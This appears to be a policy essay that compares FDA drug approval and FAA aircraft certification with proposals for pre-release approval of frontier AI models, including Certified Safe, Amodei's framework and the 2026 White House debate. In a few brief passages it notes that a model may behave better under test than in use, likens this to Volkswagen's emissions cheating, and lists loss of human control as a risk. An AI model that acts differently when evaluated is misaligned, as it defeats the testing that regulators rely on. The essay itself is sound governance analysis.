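Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

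| Patients with no event | Length of treatment | Highest rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 1 in 500 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |

The guideline itself gives the 3% figure for 100 patients over a year. The bound from all 1,500 patients, 1 in 500, is still loose for a popular drug. If a million people take the drug, a harm at that rate would affect 2,000 of them. A harm that strikes 1 patient in 10,000 has about an 86% chance of not appearing among 1,500. A company would need roughly 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

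Under the guideline, trials therefore aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) also states that some risks will become apparent only after approval. The agency asks for more patients when animal tests or similar drugs suggest a danger, or when the benefit is small. It accepts fewer, and therefore more uncertainty, for a life-threatening disease without a good treatment.

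The rule also assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial. Trials often exclude people who are frail or take several other medicines, so a clean record among healthier people is weaker evidence of the drug's safety for those excluded.

### Vioxx

The rule of three doesn't help reviewers detect when a drug makes a common illness more common. Heart attacks, for example, also happen to people who don't take the drug, so reviewers need to compare rates between groups, which takes far more patients than noticing a strange new symptom.

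The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, in May 1999. It was attractive because it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older arthritis drugs. FDA officials later told the Senate that the original safety database included about 5,000 patients who had taken Vioxx and showed no sign of increased heart attacks or strokes.

A trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis gave a warning in 2000 that Vioxx (rofecoxib) might harm the heart. Bombardier and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The FDA had already noted in a 1995 guideline that comparing two active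 drugs doesn't show how often an event would happen without treatment.

A trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths called polyps showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events caused by clots. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 patients to 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo, for a planned three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had such an event, or 1.50 per 100 patient-years of treatment, compared with 26 on placebo, or 0.78 per 100. The risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval.

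The excess was about 7 events per 1,000 people treated for a year, which is not rare by the guideline's standard. But 100 patients followed for a year, the guideline's figure, would have had about one such event without the drug and one or two with it, a difference too small to detect. The excess was detectable in the polyp trial because that trial was large, long and placebo-controlled. It took place only because Merck wanted to sell the drug for another purpose.

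### Prescribing beyond the label

The FDA controls which drugs companies may sell and how they may promote them, but it generally doesn't regulate medical practice. Doctors may therefore prescribe an approved drug for a disease, age group or dose that the label doesn't mention, which is called off-label prescribing.

Doctors commonly prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford studied how American doctors used 160 common drugs in 2001. They estimated that 21% of the uses were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. The FDA had reviewed good evidence on each drug, but for other uses.

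*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. About 12% of prescriptions were off-label. Side effects that led a doctor to stop or change the treatment were 44% more frequent in off-label use, after adjustment for differences between patients. The excess came from off-label uses without strong evidence, while those supported by good studies showed no clear difference from approved uses. The study was observational, and sicker patients may be more likely to receive unusual prescriptions, but the results suggest that the danger comes more from missing evidence than from departing from the label.

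A ban on off-label prescribing could also deny patients useful treatments. Companies have little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that anyone can manufacture, or of a use that only a few patients need, so a useful treatment may never be added to a drug's label. The American system leaves the choice to licensed professionals, who can be sued for careless prescribing, and to insurers, who may refuse to pay.

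### Studies promised after approval

Studies that the FDA requires or the company promises are supposed to reduce much of the uncertainty that remains at approval, but the record of completing them is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Moore and Furberg on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for review, but had not submitted results for the other 51 (60%).

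Some of those studies may have needed more than five years. But a company loses much of its incentive to hurry once it can sell the drug, especially if the study might produce bad news. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency's power, and its success in using it, drop sharply after a product enters the market. Prasad and Makary say the one-trial default comes with a new effort to collect data after approval. The change therefore relies on post-approval oversight, where the FDA's record is weaker.

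### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

The FDA also reviews medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts a patient's decline. The evidence for devices is often more limited than for drugs, partly because many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. Of 521 AI devices in a study that Fortune (2024) described, only 22 had submitted results from randomised trials.

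Software also changes more often than a pill. Under the ordinary rules, a company needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would discourage it from correcting a model's mistakes. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new application.

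The maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify which images to collect, which separate set to test on, how many strokes the new version must catch, and how many false alarms it may raise. The maker would not release an update that fell short. It also couldn't use the same plan to add tumour detection, because that would change the software's intended use.

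The FDA approves a procedure as well as a product here, which works because the task is narrow enough for one test to show whether an update has made the device worse. Fortune notes that the plans still don't fully suit models that learn continuously. They would suit a general-purpose model even less, because improving its ability to write code might alter its medical advice, and no test for strokes would reveal that. A plan also binds only the company that made it, while other people make many of the changes to a published model.

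### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. He compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs whose workings are also hard to understand, and argued that the United States could learn from the FDA's history without repeating its disasters. The AI Now Institute collects this and later versions of the proposal. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell wanted the depth of review to depend on the algorithm, much as the FDA treats drugs more strictly than food supplements. In 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license work above a certain scale of capability, set tests that a model must pass before release, and require independent audits. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one.

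AI Now neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It argues that FDA methods fit best where an AI product has a definite application, because a reviewer can then check whether the product is safe and effective. For the underlying general-purpose model, it doubts that anyone could list the possible harms in advance, and thinks financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. It would at least require developers to document the model and its training data, so that people reviewing the applications have that information.

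It also argues that AI policy concentrates on harm and seldom requires proof of benefit, though nobody can weigh one against the other without evidence on both. It adds that much of what we now know about drugs comes from studies that companies ran because the FDA wouldn't let them sell their drugs otherwise.

The White House took up the comparison with drug approval in spring 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order that would require future models that might create vulnerabilities to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026).

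The draft order that followed was very different from the FDA's approval process. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that companies would have given the government early access voluntarily, and that a clause ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations, whereas the FDA invites public comment on its rules and defends its decisions in court. President Trump postponed the order on 21 May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead. The order he signed on 2 June kept participation voluntary, with vetting for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). This is not approval regulation under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a bad result gives nobody the power to forbid a release.

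More than 60 of President Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also cites a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that poll, 87% of Republican voters favoured giving the government power to block models that threaten national security.

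In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of reviewer, a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

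Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, again used drug approval as a model for AI in a podcast on 6 October. A drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, which he said costs around a billion dollars, and he wanted at least that kind of requirement for AI. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, adds that he guessed there were only a year or two left before things got much worse. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he felt slightly more hopeful after a recent closed briefing for US senators. He wants developers to bear the burden of proof by producing evidence of safety for someone independent to assess, but he did not say what evidence would be enough.

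### Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs. They stress that several of these conditions came about partly through regulation, so their absence in AI today doesn't show they could never exist.

**An identifiable unit.** Legal categories such as "new molecular entity" help define the molecule that drug reviewers judge. A statute could likewise define a model version by its weights and require notice of specified changes. Legislators would still need to decide whether a model with nearly the same design and training data as an earlier one counts as new, and what happens when a customer modifies an approved model. This condition holds reasonably well for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but poorly for one whose weights are public.

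The companies that train the largest AI models are mostly well known, but they lack drug companies' decades of experience with a regulator. Over that time, drug companies built departments solely to produce records for the FDA. If training or modifying models became cheaper, many small developers could also enter the field, and they would find such work hard to afford.

Researchers know many of the likely harms of drugs and have good statistics on them. They know how to detect liver damage, for instance, and what tends to follow from it. AI evaluators can measure some specific abilities, such as exploiting software flaws, but they have no comparable record linking test scores to real-world harm. They can also miss risks they haven't imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug,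 a model may also behave better under test than in use.

Drug trials are easier for outsiders to observe than AI tests. Every drug trial in the United States starts with a filing at the FDA, and hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians see parts of the work. An AI developer can run a test privately and not disclose the result. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but Federal News Network cites an estimate that it had only about 30 staff. By comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even allowing for the small number of frontier developers, the center is very small for the work an approval regime would give it.

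Selling an unregistered medicine and training a frontier model are both hard to do unnoticed. A company can't easily sell an unregistered medicine through pharmacies and insurers. The large data centres needed to train a frontier model are hard to hide, and the firms that rent out computing power could report big training runs. Modifying an existing model would be much harder to notice.

The FDA can enforce its decisions by forbidding sales and seizing goods, and doctors and insurers provide a further check by refusing products they distrust. A government could likewise block an American company from offering an unapproved AI model to customers, but it would have much less control over developers abroad or model weights already in circulation.

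Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles. The lack of indicators seems harder to fix. A legislature with the will could create inspectors and reporting duties within a few years, but it can't legislate a reliable link between a test result and a disaster that has never happened. An approval agency could still refuse models that fail particular tests, but it would be making a much stronger claim if it declared the others safe.

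### Delay and incumbency

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against an FDA-style agency for AI. They point out that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be obsolete before it was finished. They add that each required approval would give opponents of AI another chance to obstruct it, and that developers might move abroad.

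Delay also does harm in medicine. Patients can die waiting for a good drug, just as they can die from a bad one, but deaths from delay are much harder to count. This is partly why the FDA's draft guidance accepts more uncertainty for severe diseases. Planned-change approval is one way to handle constant updates, and a licensing law could also exempt minor ones. Thierer and Chilson's point is strongest against a rule that covers every product and every update, and weaker against a review of major new frontier models. A few months' delay for those models might be acceptable if the tests can find a serious danger.

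They also expect established companies to capture the agency. Firms that help write the first rules could make compliance expensive for rivals, and open-source developers would suffer most. AI Now, which wants stronger regulation, concedes much of this. It says the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition, and it criticises both the movement of staff between agency and industry and the agency's reliance on company fees. Hinton's billion-dollar figure illustrates the worry, since a giant company could absorb that cost but it would stop most start-ups.

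An approval law could cover only frontier training, which already costs so much that few firms can attempt it. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. But a threshold high enough to spare small developers may also miss a cheap modification that makes an older model dangerous. Legislators could lower the cost of compliance with public testing facilities or fees that rise with a company's size, but they would still have to accept some burden on newcomers or some gap in coverage.

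Thierer and Chilson would leave AI to existing agencies that understand each application, such as transport or medicine. Their position is close to AI Now's view that FDA methods fit applications best, although the two sides have very different views on regulation. This approach would suit a hospital that wants a model to suggest doses. But it would leave no agency clearly responsible for abilities that don't belong to a single industry, such as breaking into computer networks, and those abilities prompted Hassett's remark.

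Drug regulation gives some reassurance to those who fear that developers would move abroad. European countries long demanded less evidence than the United States, but according to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe moved towards the stricter American approach. A drug company that moves its laboratory abroad still needs to go through FDA review to sell to Americans. The same would hold for an AI company that serves American customers from its own computers, but not for one that only posts its model weights on a foreign website.

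## Aircraft type certification

Drug regulators accept that trials may miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Aviation regulators are far stricter, requiring that each kind of system failure that could destroy a large airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can run a test that long, so much of the review process concerns what other evidence a company can offer.

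### A certificate for the design

A type certificate approves a design, not each aircraft built to it or each flight. Under the US federal regulations in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR), the certificate includes the design, its operating limits, a data sheet and the rules the design had to meet. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that an aircraft generally also needs its own airworthiness certificate to fly for an airline.

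Type certification approves an aircraft's design but does not check that each aircraft built matches it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The approved design included four bolts to hold the panel in place, but US investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without them. Another review of the design would not have caught the missing bolts. AI models have less of this problem, because every copy of a weights file is identical.

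The process starts when a company applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* generally requires the design to meet the rules in force on the application date, which keeps the requirements stable while engineers work. An application for a large aircraft lapses after five years unless the company extends it, so a company can't rely on old rules indefinitely.

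Those rules, plus any extra conditions, form the certification basis, the list of requirements for that design. Many of the requirements are very specific. *Certified Safe* gives the example that a twin-engined airliner with one engine failed must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards during take-off. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

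The company then proposes a means of compliance for each requirement, meaning the kind of evidence it will provide. Testing is central, but Alp notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a company can also rely on analysis, inspection, earlier findings or the architecture of a system. Engineers might calculate how far a wing bends, for instance, and then load a real wing to check the calculation. The FAA's own pilots repeat some of the flight tests to check the company's results.

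Once the FAA finds that the design meets every item, it issues the certificate with operating limits on such things as weight, speed, altitude and flight in icing conditions. Unlike doctors, who may prescribe a drug for a use that isn't on the label, pilots must stay within the aircraft's limits except in an emergency.

### New features and changed designs

When existing rules don't cover a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including some for the stairs between its two decks.

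How well special conditions work depends on how well people understand the new technology. The FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries in 2007, and Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft gave off smoke within ten days. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then, so the rate was at least 200 times Boeing's estimate. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery and its enclosure.

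Manufacturers often revise an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. A second eCFR section titled *Designation of applicable regulations* governs these changes. By default, the changed areas must meet the rules in force when the company applies for the change. The company may use older rules if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the area in question, or if following the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

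Testing whether the assumptions behind an approval still hold would suit AI better than testing the size of a change, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo the safety training on which the approval relied.

A company that makes a major change to another manufacturer's design needs a supplemental type certificate. A firm that turns old airliners into freighters, for example, must show that the new cargo door and stronger floor comply with airworthiness standards. The original manufacturer doesn't have to foresee the conversion. In the hospital case, a similar rule would put the burden on the supplier that fine-tuned the model. But many thousands of people modify AI models, far more than the few companies that convert airliners.

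### Company staff who act for the regulator

By law, the FAA may delegate checks to qualified people outside the agency, and it authorises units inside large manufacturers to do this work. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they act for the FAA when they find that part of a design complies with its rules. The FAA decides which findings to make itself.

Delegation saves the FAA money. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegation also uses the people who know the design best. But those people depend on the company for their careers, and the FAA may learn only what they pass on. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who did this work perceived undue pressure.

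An AI regulator with few staff would face the same temptation to delegate.

### Where one in a billion comes from

For a large aircraft, engineers list the ways each system could stop working or do the wrong thing. They put each failure condition into one of five classes according to its effects. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much care developers must take with any software involved.

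| Class of failure | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
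| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | May be more frequent | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

Regulators derived the strictest target from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

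1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the aircraft would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once in 10 million hours.

The rule of three, which limits what can be concluded from a drug trial with no adverse events, also applies to flight tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours, a company would need about 3 billion hours without one. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years, and they would be carrying passengers during the test.

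### Calculating what nobody can test

Manufacturers instead test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole system. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that engineers can measure by running many computers at once. If an aircraft has two independent computers and can fly with one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is one-tenth of the target rate.

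The calculation is wrong if the computers aren't fully independent. Suppose one failure in 1,000 disables both, perhaps because they share a power supply. Then the chance of losing both in a given hour is at least 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the allowed rate.

Engineers look for such weaknesses in two ways. In a fault tree, they start with a disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each part and work out what would happen if it failed. They also look for single events that could disable several backups at once. In 1989 an engine in the tail of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together there. The crew lost normal control of the aircraft, and 112 people died. The current rule requires that no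 single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out, and because two computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment. The industry standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and check software rather than a failure rate. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and Level E has none.

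Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At Level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might raise wing panels to slow the aircraft only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. This decision needs at least three tests, one with both conditions true and two in which only one condition is false, a different one each time. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

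This method does not produce a probability that the software will fail. Regulators rely on the judgement that careful development leaves few dangerous mistakes, and decades of airline service support that judgement. But the method mainly checks whether software meets its requirements. If the requirements are dangerous, the software can pass every test and still cause a crash.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design first certified in 1967. The new version had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

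Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement confirmed that the aircraft was in an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees without the second measurement. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. A major failure may happen once per 100,000 flight hours, so a fleet flying 10 million hours a year could have 100 a year and still meet the target. That would be tolerable only if pilots could deal with practically every one. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the same fleet would have been allowed one in 100 years, and a design that depended on a single sensor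 could not have passed.

The "major" classification relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail but didn't reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that a real sensor failure also set off other alarms, including a stall warning that shook the control column. The House committee reported that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

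On 29 October 2018, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA warned pilots and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after similar false readings, killing 157 people. The crew had cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing's instructions required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

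An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 expansion of MCAS but that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not given those engineers a revised safety assessment. The FAA group responsible for pilot training also did not know about the change and had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group.

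Delegation made these failures easier to miss. Boeing's employees handled much of the detailed review, and the FAA had no reliable way to learn that an important assumption had changed. More flight testing of the kind Boeing had already done might not have helped. The FAA needed to know what MCAS could do after the change and to check how ordinary pilots would respond when it went wrong.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each member of a manufacturer's review unit, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with the members' work. The agency cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about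 how people will behave.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The Act kept delegation, and there is still pressure to certify new technology faster. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), a bill from February, would revisit the FAA's guidance on delegation.

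### Machine learning on aircraft

Engineers want to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Such software doesn't fit DO-178C well, because developers can't trace its behaviour to particular requirements.

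The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes where the usual evidence that software meets its requirements falls short for neural networks. Engineers can normally derive detailed requirements from broader ones and then explain how the code meets them. A neural network's behaviour comes from weights set during training, and nobody can show which weights meet which requirement. Testing every line of code doesn't solve the problem, because the code is largely simple arithmetic repeated many times. A few tests could run all of it and reveal little about how the network behaves.

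According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, besides achieving high accuracy in tests, engineers must find a model's limits, including how it performs in rare weather or with incomplete sensor data.

The FAA distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed while in use. Its developer can collect data from flights and train a new version on the ground, but each version needs its own safety assurance before it flies. The FAA expects its existing broad rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, although it needs new methods for showing that a system complies.

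Learning AI continues to change in operation, so nobody can approve each version in advance. Engineers would have to provide assurance about the learning process itself, and the FAA still treats this as a research problem. The agency suggests that these systems may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

Most general-purpose models are learned AI in this sense, since their weights stay fixed until the next version. But the category provides less assurance about them than about a landing camera, because customers can still add instructions and tools.

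The FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before moving to airliners. It also wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm rather than a human-like copilot, so that responsibility stays with the designer.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship with the people using it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes the levels:

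- Level 0 software gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps people make decisions.
- Level 2 can take decisions or actions automatically while a person supervises.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA advises regulators to ask applicants what the system is for, what its limits are and what people should not use it for. Applicants should also explain how they chose their data and how they will detect whether the system's performance declines in service. These questions assume that the system has a declared range of operation. A company can answer them fairly precisely for software that recognises a runway, but much less precisely for a chatbot that also writes code.

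In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI classification and systems that learn from data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, and would extend it to generative AI later.

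A draft concept paper followed in June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's consultation notice (2026), it adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of this guidance affects projects before it becomes a general rule, since EASA has already applied earlier concept papers through special conditions.

Industry standards are also taking time. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish their main guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's annual report, issued that June, still listed them as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report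 published the same month, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Aviation regulators are therefore still working out how to certify neural networks that perform one well-defined task.

### Applying the process to frontier models

*Certified Safe* nevertheless takes the FAA's process as its main model for regulating frontier AI, and points to aviation's safety record. At the time, American commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to the safety record, so type certification explains only part of it.

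Under the proposal, a developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would report the plan and then need permission to begin. Its application would describe the model, data, training schedule and data centre security, and include the developer's predictions of the model's abilities at various points in training. The regulator would compare these predictions with test results during training. If the model became much more capable than predicted, the regulator could require stronger safeguards or pause training.

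During training, the two sides would also agree on a certification basis and a plan for testing each item in it. *Certified Safe* calls for specific and comprehensive requirements, with a reliable test for each. The regulator could add special conditions for new abilities. For example, if tests during training suggested that a model could browse the internet by itself, the developer might have to show that the model follows websites' instructions to automated visitors.

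The developer would run the agreed tests after training. Regulators would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. This is meant to prevent fraud like Volkswagen's. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving.

A second approval would allow release only in the settings listed on a "model deployment card", much like an aircraft's operating limits. The developer would then have to report incidents, accept inspections and test the model again as new tools made it more capable. Like other conditions on release, the card would be hard to enforce once the weights were public.

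Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also chose aviation as a model in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency laws made sense while the risks were uncertain, but that Mythos had shown the need for binding rules. He wants a qualified third party to test powerful models for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
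- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government would be able to block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei would limit its power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) is less like the FAA's process than the essay suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. But the framework doesn't require the evaluator to approve each model before release.

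It also presents several options for the power to block a model. Under one, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under another, it would have to go to court. These limits would make political abuse harder but could delay action against a dangerous model. The scheme would be approval regulation only if a government also required developers to wait for a decision before release.

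Anthropic would be subject to these rules, and it has an interest in how they affect its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small developers, which weakens that charge somewhat.

### An airliner's task and a model's

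Critics can object that aircraft are much easier to assess than AI models. The same physical laws apply in every test, so engineers can measure a wing under some conditions and calculate how it will behave under others. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory for predicting what a model will do with new instructions or tools. People also deliberately search for weaknesses in models, whereas most hazards in aircraft certification, such as ice and worn parts, don't adapt to the defences against them.

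Aviation regulators can also draw on long service records. Many aircraft parts have flown for millions of hours, while developers often replace a frontier model within a year. An airliner's task is bounded, so engineers can list most of the important ways it could fail. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this, rating both writing a comprehensive list of requirements for AI and demonstrating that a model meets them as "deep" challenges that will need significant further work.

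Redundancy is also harder to achieve. A developer could use one model to check another, but two copies of the same model are likely to share faults, and separately developed models may share some because their training data is similar. Without good evidence of how often the models fail together, nobody can justify multiplying their failure rates as engineers do for independent flight computers.

But aviation did not start with these advantages. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927, long before jet airliners or the one-in-a-billion target. Regulators gradually built up their requirements from tests, accidents and service reports. An AI regulator could likewise begin with an agreed list of requirements, independent checks and mandatory incident reports, then make its standards more precise as evidence accumulates.

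Limiting the review to a few severe risks would also make it more manageable. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network. If the model succeeds, the regulator has a concrete reason to refuse release or demand stronger safeguards, though a failed attempt would not prove the model safe.

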